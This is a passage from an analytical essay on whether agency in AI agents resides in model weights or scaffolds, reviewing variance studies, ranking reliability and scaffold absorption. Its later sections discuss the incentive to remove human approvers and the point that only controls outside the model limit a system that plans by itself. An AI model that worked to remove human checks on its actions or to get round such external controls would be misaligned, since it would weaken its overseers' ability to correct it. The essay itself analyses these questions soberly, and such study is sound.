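These percentages seem to contradict the first grid more than they do, because the two papers use different units. Dan and colleagues analyse single attempts, each of which succeeds or fails, while Zhang and colleagues analyse averages over 100 tasks, which smooth out most of the luck and the differences between tasks. Either grid can be converted to the other's scale. For single attempts, the total variance is 100² × p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. In the grid of Zhang and colleagues, p is 0.58, so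 the total is about 2,434 and the scaffold's 16.67 is only 0.7% of it.

| Measure | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58% | 94% |
| Average variance across scaffolds | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| Average variance across models | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| Ratio of the two | 7.8 | 0.22 |
| Scaffold's share of variance in single attempts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Model's share of variance in single attempts | 0.02% | 2.7% |

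So the same scaffolds account for 88% of the variance in one sense and 0.7% in the other, and both figures are correct. A small share in the second sense can still include a useful improvement. In the grid of Zhang and colleagues, the 0.7% includes an average gain of 10 points from replacing the minimal scaffold with the full one.

The order of model and scaffold reverses partly because the two studies compared different ranges of scaffolds, not because of the units. Zhang and colleagues designed their scaffolds to differ in how well they handle errors and long histories, while Dan and colleagues compared three finished coding products that people already use. Developers have presumably removed the worst faults from all three, so changing the scaffold has less room to improve results.

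The tasks also differ. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve about 96% of them in any scaffold, so a better scaffold has almost no room to raise their scores. On a subset of 51 harder tasks, Kimi K3 solved 41 with Pi and 45 with either of the other scaffolds, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32. The choice of models affects the ratio here too, as in the first grid. Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two models, and excluding it raises the ratio from 0.22 to about 0.8, but most of the remaining differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

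The 0.3% also leaves out some of what a scaffold does. With one attempt per task, the effects of a scaffold that helps on some tasks and hurts on others count toward the unexplained 65%, not the scaffold's share. The score also doesn't measure token use. Kimi K3 used about 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number with every scaffold.

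### Medical tasks and customer service

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The tasks fall into four groups: clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and operating hospital websites. Averaged over the groups, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in the mean scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12%, and differences between runs for 18%.

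Results varied widely around those averages. For patient histories, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%. For clinical data, where success was rare, chance differences between runs accounted for 40%. The ratio that Zhang and colleagues use ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 across the four groups when all five models were in the grid. With only the three models that Wang and colleagues feature in their main results, the ratio for patient histories was 1.45. The choice of models therefore changed which factor had the larger effect, as in the example with the invented fourth model.

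Wang and colleagues also found that, for calculations and patient histories, scaffolds differed mostly in whether the system delivered an answer at all. The share of questions answered varied by up to 54 percentage points for a single model. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. This fits the idea that a poor scaffold keeps a model from showing an ability it has, although delivering an answer before time runs out is also part of the task.

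A separate experiment used a scaffold built for the study and switched off one function at a time. Without summaries of older material, Qwen3.6's history exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 attempts at the website tasks, and the model's score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. Removing the planning tool didn't change Qwen3.6's score on those tasks, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.18 to zero, and its typical attempt shortened from about 176 turns to 63. Keeping a plan in view seems to supply persistence that GPT-OSS-120B needs and Qwen3.6 doesn't, so how much agency a planning tool adds depends on the model.

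*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller test on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Switching scaffolds changed one model's success rate by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. The scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. The researchers warn that chance alone could produce shifts of about that size, and the differences were not statistically significant.

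### Why a share of variance does not locate agency

Better experiments would give more precise shares of variance for the model and the scaffold, but no share could settle where agency lies. The geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) explains the difficulty for heritability, which is the share of the variance in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences. Lewontin argues that heritability describes a particular population in a particular range of environments, and not, as people often assume, how far genes rather than surroundings cause the trait. If everyone grows up in nearly identical conditions, genetic differences account for almost all the remaining variation in height, so its heritability rises even though genes have become no more important to anyone's growth.

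The number of fingers people have is the opposite case. Most people with fewer than ten fingers lost some in accidents, so genetic differences explain little of the variation. But genes are essential to growing fingers.

The same is true of the model's 3% share of the variance in the grid of Zhang and colleagues. All three models can read Python, trace an error message to its source and write a plausible repair. These shared abilities may contribute a lot to the models' success, but they add nothing to the variance between them. Likewise, the loop and message history that all three scaffolds share add nothing to the variance between scaffolds.

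In another of Lewontin's examples, two people build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much of the wall is due to each. Agents are mostly like the second case, as two extremes show. A bare model can't fix main.py because nothing runs its commands, and untrained weights can't fix it in any scaffold because they produce gibberish.

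Put these cases in a small grid and suppose that trained weights in a working scaffold score 60:

| | No scaffold | Working scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | 0 | 0 |
| Trained weights | 0 | 60 |

The average score across the four combinations is 15. The two rows average 0 and 30, so the variance due to the weights is 15² = 225. The columns give the same figure for the scaffold. The total variance is 675, which leaves 225 for the interaction. The weights, the scaffold and the interaction therefore each account for exactly a third of the variance, and they would still do so if the working system scored 10 or 100. The same split would appear for any two things that are useless without each other, such as a lock and its key, so it shows only that both are necessary.

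The grid also leaves out how much harder it is to replace the model than the scaffold, which matters a good deal to the dispute. A programmer can replace a 60-line loop in an afternoon, while replacing the weights of a leading model takes a very expensive training run. This difference in cost helps determine who can build an agent, but it doesn't establish where the agency is.

A system with untrained weights can still score above zero, because a scaffold can do the whole job without them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found something close to this in ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which a system must download pages of trade records, remove duplicates and submit the rest. The original scaffold did all the downloading, retrying, cleaning and submitting. A script with no language model scored 96.8, while two leading models scored 97.5. In a later test with that scaffold, seven models submitted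 identical files, so the choice of model explained none of the variance.

The researchers then gave the same seven models a scaffold that left those decisions to them, and compared the submissions with the correct records. Four models scored a perfect 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and two scored 0. The models' abilities had not changed, but their share of the variance rose from nothing to nearly everything because a programmer had moved the decisions from the scaffold to the model. Since an engineering choice can determine the model's share, a large share is poor evidence of agency in the weights, and a small share is equally poor evidence for the tool view.

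As with FunSearch and the coding agent, knowing which component makes the decisions helps locate the agency. Fixed code made nearly all of them in the original ComtradeBench scaffold, whereas the model did in the revised one. The scores confirm that this change had an effect, but they don't help locate the agency.

### How far results carry over to another scaffold

Factorial experiments are much better at answering the practical question of whether a result from one scaffold will hold in another. If a model's lead over its rivals survives most changes of scaffold, we can reasonably treat it as a lasting difference between the weights, but if the lead disappears, it depended on pairing the model with a particular scaffold.

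Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, offer evidence that leads mostly survive. They adapt item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate both the ability of students and the difficulty of questions. In their version, the model has an ability θ<sub>m</sub>, the scaffold has an ability θ<sub>s</sub>, and the task has a difficulty β<sub>j</sub>. The chance of success is:

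P(success) = σ(θ<sub>m</sub> + θ<sub>s</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

This formula includes no interaction between model and scaffold. If it were exactly right, models would rank in the same order in every scaffold.

The test used pairings of a model and a scaffold that were missing from the data used to fit the formula, though each had appeared there in other pairings. Accuracy was measured as the probability that the formula ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. A version fitted to all the results, including the ones it had to predict, reached only 0.949 and 0.935.

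This is good evidence that estimating separate abilities for models and scaffolds helps prediction, but weaker evidence that interactions are small. A baseline that used only how often other agents had solved each task scored 0.852 and 0.839. Builders also probably submit the pairings that work best, so leaderboards contain few examples of a model in a scaffold that doesn't suit it. Ge and colleagues caution that the two abilities may stop being independent as companies train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

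Their formula also helps explain why scaffolds seem to matter little when scores are high. Adding 1 to the scaffold's ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. In the grid of Dan and colleagues, moving from Pi to OpenCode added 7.5 points for Inkling and only 1.7 for Kimi K3. The gains are much closer when measured by the odds of success, which roughly doubled for Inkling and rose by a factor of about 1.8 for Kimi K3. The odds hardly changed for GLM-5.3.

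The size of the interaction between model and scaffold depends on the scale used to measure it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both lost 34 percentage points when they moved to the generalist scaffold, so the interaction is zero in percentage points. But Sonnet's odds of success fell by a factor of about 4 and GPT-5's by a factor of about 6, so there is an interaction in odds, and neither scale is the natural one for measuring agency.

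Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure directly how well rankings hold up. They reanalysed nearly 30,000 attempts from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covering nine benchmarks. They define reliability as the share of the differences in measured scores that would persist under new conditions of the same kind. For ranking models on one benchmark, with n<sub>i</sub> tasks and n<sub>a</sub> scaffolds, it is:

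reliability = σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>IM</sub>/n<sub>i</sub> + σ²<sub>MA</sub>/n<sub>a</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>/(n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>a</sub>))

Here σ²<sub>M</sub> is the variance from lasting differences between models, σ²<sub>IM</sub> from interactions between models and tasks, and σ²<sub>MA</sub> from interactions between models and scaffolds, while σ²<sub>e</sub> is the remaining variance. The scaffold's average effect doesn't appear because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking.

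Adding tasks shrinks two terms in the denominator, but only adding scaffolds shrinks the model-scaffold interaction term. On these benchmarks, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.10. A leaderboard that tests every model in one scaffold can therefore measure performance in that scaffold very precisely without reliably showing how the models rank across scaffolds.

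Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. The reliability of rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two scaffolds. The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which involves using websites. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

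Some kinds of tasks support the agent view more than others. A model that reproduces papers well in one scaffold will probably do so in another, while its position on a web-browsing leaderboard may depend mostly on the browser tools. Hardy and colleagues also estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds with the same average score can therefore fail at different tasks, which matters to anyone who needs a specific task done.

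Some differences between models seem to last across conditions. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's general ability from all nine benchmarks together, adjusting for the scaffolds, and compared the result with rankings on four other agent benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of the scores. Each comparison covered between 6 and 20 models, so the figures are uncertain, but the agent view would predict a lasting difference between sets of weights, and such a difference would be hard to explain if scaffolds determined nearly all of an agent's performance.

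All these experiments measure success at assigned tasks, so they concern agentic capability and not what a system tends to do unasked. Even for capability, Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. That is a problem for safety rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain score. A model could score below the threshold in the developer's scaffold and above it in a customer's, even if both scaffolds rank every model in the same order.

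## Scaffold functions that move into the model, and scaffolds written by models

Developers keep changing how work is divided between models and scaffolds, although experiments that swap the two take that division as given. Programmers used to write prompts or loops to make a model reason before answering, check its work, retry after an error or summarise a long history. Many current models do these things because developers trained them to.

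### From a prompt to a trained habit

Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest example. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more multi-step problems when the prompt asked them to work through the steps or showed them worked examples. These prompts were part of the scaffold, and without them a model would often answer immediately. ReAct, a prompting method from October 2022, had the model alternate between reasoning, acting and observing the result. McAteer (2026) points out in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that this loop existed only as a prompt.

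Developers can then use the records of such runs as training data. They sample many attempts, keep the ones that end in a correct answer, and train the model to produce the same reasoning without the instruction. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) applies a similar method to whole agent runs. Reinforcement learning goes further by rewarding any reasoning that leads to success, including reasoning that no prompt described. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 model reasoned at length before answering, even when the user didn't ask it to.

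The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a later refinement in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). During training, each prompt included a number for reasoning effort, and the penalty for long reasoning shrank as the number rose. Increasing the number from 25 to 100 raises the finished model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but makes its outputs much longer. The model learned to reason in training, and the prompt now only adjusts how much it does so.

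Summarising has moved only partly into the model. McAteer quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through compaction". The model has learned to work with summaries of its own history, but software still has to store each summary and replace the old messages with it.

Scaffolding can also stop being useful as models improve. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an engineer's blog post, describes a research tool that Lance Martin built in 2024, when models couldn't reliably call tools in a loop. His program split each report into sections, which parallel workers researched and wrote. Once models could call tools reliably, he rebuilt the system but kept the parallel writing, which produced disjointed reports. The system improved when he moved all the writing to a single final step.

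### Whether the behaviour survives without the scaffold

Anecdotes like Martin's don't show that a model absorbed anything, since a better model might simply need less help. Researchers can test absorption more directly by training a model on runs from a scaffold and then removing the scaffold.

*Harness-Zero* (2026) identifies 28 behaviours that a model showed on certain tasks in an optimised scaffold but never in a plain one. After training on the optimised scaffold, the model showed 82.3% of them on the same tasks without it. The untrained model scores zero because the researchers chose tasks on which it hadn't shown the behaviour. If rerun, it might show a few of the behaviours by chance, but it is very unlikely to show 82%.

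Other experiments measure success rather than behaviour. *SkillScaffold* (2026) gave a model written advice during reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks where all its unaided attempts failed. It then retested later versions of the model without the advice, on tasks where the advice had helped early in training. Success rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points on four benchmarks, although the gain on one could have been due to chance. These were training tasks, so some of the gain may come from ordinary practice.

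Absorption can also be partial. In *PATS* (2026), a small model assigned higher probability to successful runs when given written advice. After 50 training steps this gain had shrunk by 38.3%, so most of what the advice contributed was still outside the weights.

A scaffold that helps a model before training can even hurt it once the model has learned to do the scaffold's job. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) trained a model on legal cases with a scaffold that drafts an answer and then checks it against similar cases. The trained model compared possible charges by itself and did at least as well without the scaffold. When the researchers put the scaffold back, the cases it retrieved often pointed to obvious but wrong charges and replaced the model's own comparison.

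### Gains in a fixed scaffold, and a doubtful narrowing

If models are absorbing scaffold functions, newer models should do better in an unchanged scaffold, and the choice of scaffold should matter less. Guo and colleagues collected public results for Anthropic's Claude models on SWE-bench Verified that seem to show both.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
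| SWE-agent, June 2024 entry | 33.6% | – | – |
| SWE-agent with tools | 49.0% | 72.4% | 73.2% (Opus 4) |
| Agentless | 50.8% | – | – |
| AutoCodeRover | 51.8% | – | – |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 70.4% | 77.6% (Opus 4.5) |
| PatchPilot | 53.6% | – | – |
| mini-SWE-agent | – | 64.9% | 76.8% (Opus 4.5) |

With the scaffold fixed, SWE-agent with tools went from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Opus 4. This large gain shows that the newer weights contribute more, but not that they took over functions a scaffold used to perform, because a model that knew more about Python would also score higher.

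The evidence for narrowing is much weaker. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, a spread of 20 points, while scores for the Opus models ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of only 4.4 points. But the Opus range mixes two models, with the lowest score from Opus 4 and the other two from Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues also mention that Opus 4 scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, so that model's scores alone differ by 5.6 points between two scaffolds. The benchmark's ceiling also leaves less room for high scores to differ.

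The older model's wide range also depends on one entry. Without the SWE-agent result from June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points, which is almost the same as for the Opus models. The Opus models don't show a narrower spread in odds either, a measure that accounts for the 100% limit on scores. With the same entry excluded, the odds of success with the best scaffold were 1.20 times those with the worst for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1.27 times for the Opus models. The scaffolds themselves may have converged after mid-2024, as developers copied what worked.

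Terminal-Bench 2.0 doesn't show a clear narrowing either. Depending on the scaffold, GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6%, the later GPT-5.3-Codex between 64.7% and 78.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 58.0% and 76.4%. Among 20 models with at least three results each, the median range was 13.6 points. Newer models again did much better in the same scaffold. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 scored 49.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2%. These are public submissions with different prompts and budgets, so they can't give a precise trend, but they don't support the claim that scaffolds are ceasing to matter.

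### A model trained across many scaffolds

DeepSeek tested how well one model carries over to different scaffolds by running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in eight configurations with the same weights, tasks and sampling settings. Both benchmarks consist of coding and command-line work. The last column shows which scaffolds DeepSeek names in its account of the model's reinforcement learning.

| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Named in training |
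|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% | No |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, program-writing mode | 67.6% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% | Yes |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% | No |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% | Yes |

DeepSeek concludes that the model's agentic capabilities transfer well, and attributes this to training on varied environments, tool descriptions and interaction formats. The scores are fairly close, with ranges of 8.7 and 6.5 points. But most of the scaffolds were also used in training, so the results mainly show that the model works in scaffolds it was trained on.

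Only two of the scaffolds test whether the model's performance transfers to a new scaffold, and neither does so cleanly. Mini-SWE gives the model a single shell tool, much like DeepSeek's own Minimal mode, so the model may do well in it with little transfer. Codex is less familiar, and the model scored about as well in it as in OpenCode, which it had trained on. This is mild evidence of transfer. Testing the explanation would require a second model trained for just as long but in only one scaffold.

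*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* argues that models usually do best in the scaffold their developer trained them in, because other tools and loops are unfamiliar. It also gives an exception, which shows that practice with a scaffold doesn't make up for a function the scaffold lacks. On a benchmark that rewards memory, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 41.6% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 59.1% in Letta Code, which another company built around a memory store.

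A skill acquired this way is both a capacity of the weights and a product of earlier engineering. If another company received DeepSeek's weights, it would get the skill of working in many scaffolds with them, even without the training software. But engineers deliberately put that skill in the weights by building the practice environments and deciding what to reward. DeepSeek says that better data and environments account for essentially all the gains from this stage of training, which used no new algorithm.

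### What a model may be too small to absorb

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) ask whether a model can always absorb its scaffold. They trained tiny transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on two puzzles. One was to produce Dyck strings, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. The other was a small version of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes a box through a grid onto a target.

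Gai and colleagues then added two scaffolds that search. In one, the model proposes a step, a checker estimates the chance of finishing successfully from there, and the scaffold keeps or retracts the step. In the other, used for Sokoban, the scaffold keeps a list of positions, picks the one that looks closest to a solution, and tries the two moves that the model rates highest. They recorded these searches, including the dead ends, and trained student models to reproduce them without a scaffold.

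Students of the same size as the original model never matched the model with its scaffold. Those that started from the original model scored close to what it scored without the scaffold, and those trained from scratch did worse. Adding more recorded searches, training for longer or mixing in different puzzles made little difference.

Three other changes did help. Larger students eventually matched and then beat the small model with its scaffold. A simpler scaffold, which deletes a fixed number of symbols after an error and tries again, was easier to absorb. A student of the original size matched it on familiar puzzles but not fully on unfamiliar ones. In an arithmetic task with 20 steps, a model that had learned to write out only a few steps depended heavily on its scaffold, while one that wrote out 19 or 20 did equally well with or without one.

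Their theorem explains why size and written steps could matter. It concerns deciding whether any route leads from point s to point t on a map of N points joined by one-way links. The model only has to check whether a given link exists. The scaffold starts at s, visits every point one link away, then every point two links away, and so on, recording where it has been. It always gets the right answer with at most N² checks by the model.

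A student without the scaffold has to decide from the whole map. A transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of rounds of computation, however large the map is. Under standard assumptions, everything such a network can compute is in the class TC⁰. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in the class NL. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NL are outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no student of this kind whose size grows only polynomially with the map can answer correctly for every map.

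Letting the student write a short chain of reasoning doesn't help. If the chain draws on k symbols and has c log₂ n of them, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant, the number of possible chains is:

k<sup>c log₂ n</sup> = n<sup>c log₂ k</sup>

That number grows only polynomially with n, so a network with a few more layers could check every chain in parallel. But these chains are short. With c = 1 and an input of a million symbols, a chain has about 20 symbols, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at maximum effort writes about 11,400 tokens per answer on a mathematics contest. Longer chains can let a transformer compute more, so the theorem doesn't rule out current reasoning models absorbing a search.

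The result is a clear counterexample to the argument for latent capacity. The scaffold contains no map or route, yet if the conjecture holds, the weights alone can't do the task. The scaffold supplies a general procedure, a memory and as many steps as the problem needs. But it also always determines where to look next, and a line of ordinary code could replace the model. The result therefore applies more directly to systems like FunSearch than to a thin coding loop in which the model chooses the steps.

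Gai and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic test of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on competition mathematics. The largest scaffold used 85 calls to collect 64 attempts and combine them in groups of four until one answer remained. It reached 43.6%, while student models of the same size levelled off near 36%. Moving to a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. The researchers had switched off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode, so the test measures how much a scaffold adds when a model can't use a way of reasoning it had already learned in training.

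These results fit the successes of *Harness-Zero* and similar work fairly well. A model can easily absorb a habit such as checking a draft, but a long search may require a larger model or much more written reasoning. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* likewise finds that how well a scaffold's gains move into the weights depends on model size.

### Scaffolds that models write

A model can also provide scaffold functions by writing scaffold code, without those functions entering its weights. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* describes a small browser agent in which the model can edit the file of functions it uses to control the browser. When it needs to upload a file and has no function for that, it writes one and continues. The new function is part of the scaffold, but no human programmer chose its contents.

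Two systems automatically improve whole scaffolds. Meta-Harness uses test results to guide a search over versions of a scaffold's code. Agentic Harness Engineering uses detailed records of a coding agent's runs to revise the agent's scaffold, while the underlying model stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks out of 89.

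Meta-Harness scored 76.4% on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 62.9% for a standard scaffold called Terminus 2, according to figures that Guo and colleagues compiled. It also used about 755,000 input tokens in a typical attempt, compared with 79,000 for Terminus 2. The search improved the model's score partly by giving it far more input.

An automatic search doesn't guarantee a better scaffold than a simple one written by hand. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Agentic Harness Engineering started with only a shell and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Mini-SWE-agent scores about 74% on the same benchmark without search, though possibly with a different model. When Lehmann and Vahdati had models revise their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, the average gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

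People still set the goal of these searches by choosing the benchmark, whose test scripts determine what counts as success. They also set the budget, and Terminal-Bench's rules prohibit entrants from extending the time limits or adding memory. As in FunSearch, the scoring rule defines the overall goal, even though a model may write nearly everything else.

Some of this work is also moving to models. DeepSeek trains its model to write practice tasks, each with its own environment and test, and rewards it for tasks that are hard and correct. Other agents then attempt the tasks, inspect them and repair faulty ones. People chose difficulty and correctness as the standards, but they no longer write each test.

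### Scaffolds that keep growing

If models steadily took over their scaffolds' functions, the scaffolds should shrink. McAteer reports one such case, in which Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said his team had deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. But Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that as Anthropic's models improved, it redesigned Claude Code's components rather than removing them. Both could be true, since a product can need fewer instructions but just as much code.

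*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined 35 releases of Qwen Code, another coding agent, with the same model in each. The scaffold became steadily more complex and token use nearly doubled, but the agent didn't get better overall at its tasks. This counts against the prediction that scaffolds will shrink, but it doesn't show that models need the extra code, because software often accumulates features for other reasons.

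DeepSeek's experiments with teams of agents are better evidence that new scaffold functions can help strong models. A lead agent creates teammates, assigns them tasks and exchanges messages with them through software that also tracks who is doing what. Teams met the success standard in 30.0% of attempts on a benchmark of large programming projects, compared with 20.4% for single agents, with eight hours allowed per task. DeepSeek had trained the model to work in teams, so the model's skill and the software developed together. The results are preliminary, and a team can do more computing than one agent in the same time.

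So developers can move old functions into the weights while adding new ones outside for longer and harder tasks. Some functions can't move. A model can learn when to save a note, but the note needs storage outside the weights. A model can learn to ask before deleting a file, but a permission rule has to hold even when the model doesn't ask. McAteer likewise says that a model that absorbed its permissions would have dissolved them.

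### What a moving boundary does to the two views

When functions move into the weights, this weakens the tool view's claim about where a capacity is located more than its claim about where the capacity comes from. Engineers still create the capacity to plan when they train a model, but the model then brings it to every scaffold. A designer who leaves out the planning module can no longer assume that the system won't plan. Only controls outside the model, such as limits on access, running time and stored memory, remain effective.

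More of what a system needs is now in the model's weights, which supports the agent view, but the view's claim that scaffolds reveal a latent capacity becomes less accurate. A model from 2022 that reasoned well only when prompted had some capacity to reason, but it didn't yet have the skill that later models acquired through reinforcement learning. If a scaffold makes a system plan well this year and next year's model plans well without it, the new model may have learned from examples the scaffold supplied.

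A high score from an elaborate scaffold can therefore indicate what a later model might learn to do in a thin loop, even if it is weak evidence of what the present weights could do in one. Neither view emphasises this use of such results. The forecast is more reliable for short routines, such as checking a draft, than for long searches, which the next model may still be too small to learn.

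## Whether competition will reliably unlock latent agency

The agent view includes a forecast as well as a claim about the weights. It predicts that somebody will soon bring out whatever agency a model can support, because doing so pays. The argument runs as follows:

1. Buyers value an AI system that acts more than one that only advises.
2. Turning a trained model into a system that acts costs little compared with training it.
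3. Many parties can do this, so one company's restraint doesn't prevent it.
4. So if a model has a latent capacity for agency, someone will soon use it.

### Why an agent might be worth more than a tool

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the best-known case that agent AIs are more valuable than tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was answering Holden Karnofsky's 2011 suggestion that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

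Gwern objects that a person who has to approve every action becomes a bottleneck. Suppose a task takes ten minutes, nine for the AI system and one for the person checking it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If the system becomes ten times faster, the task takes 1.9 minutes, and removing the person saves 53%. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves, even if that person works as well as ever.

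People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and which outside resources to use. An agent can also match any tool by choosing not to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But many of his examples concern choices inside a computation, such as selecting the parts of an input that matter most through attention, which a bare model does within a single call. They support the idea that making choices improves learning, but they give developers less reason to let a system act in the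 world.

Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He concedes that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt agents.

### What it costs to add the missing parts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised "unhobbling" in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He uses the term for improvements that unlock a model's abilities without training a better base model, often using a fraction of the original computing power. On a set of agentic tasks from the evaluation group METR, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. The version OpenAI trained further for release scored 20%, and better training, tools and scaffolding later raised this to nearly 40%.

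Aschenbrenner's list of "unhobbling" methods includes both scaffolds, which leave a model's weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes them. Like "elicitation", the word suggests that the ability was there all along, even when the method involves further training. The rise from 5% to 20% came from further training, and the later gain came from a mix of training and scaffolding. These figures therefore show that a base model's score can understate how capable its developer can soon make it, but they don't show how much ability a scaffold alone can unlock.

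Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common scale for such gains. Let C be the computing used to train a model, and C′ the computing needed to train a model that performs equally well without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues give an example that uses HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and LATS, a scaffold that has the model write code, test it and explore several alternatives. GPT-3.5 in LATS scored higher than GPT-4 did with only a basic prompt. They estimate that GPT-4 took 10 times as much computing to train as GPT-3.5. Matching that score without the scaffold would therefore take more than 10 times GPT-3.5's training compute, so the gain is above 10. LATS required no further training, but it used about 80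 times as much computing per problem.

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" estimates that most of the techniques it surveys improve performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would. Those that need extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. The paper puts the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which many companies could afford. Building the software has presumably become cheaper now that models can write scaffolds themselves.

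The figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from other researchers' results on GPT-4 and earlier models, and developers have since trained some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into models directly. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate.

The measure also can't be applied to many of the tasks that matter most to a dispute about agency. It works only if enough extra training would let a model do without the scaffold. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for tasks such as synthesising chemicals, because a bare model can't do them at all. No amount of training would let a single model call operate a laboratory robot, so C′ doesn't exist. A gain of 10 on HumanEval means that a scaffold helped a model solve programming problems, which doesn't imply that it released ten times as much agency.

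### The same kind of loop in 2023 and in 2026

Auto-GPT is the best early test of how reliably competition unlocks agency, and its rapid popularity shows that people needed little encouragement to build agents. It prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into subtasks, order them, store them in memory and carry them out, with access to the internet. Davidson and colleagues report that it was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

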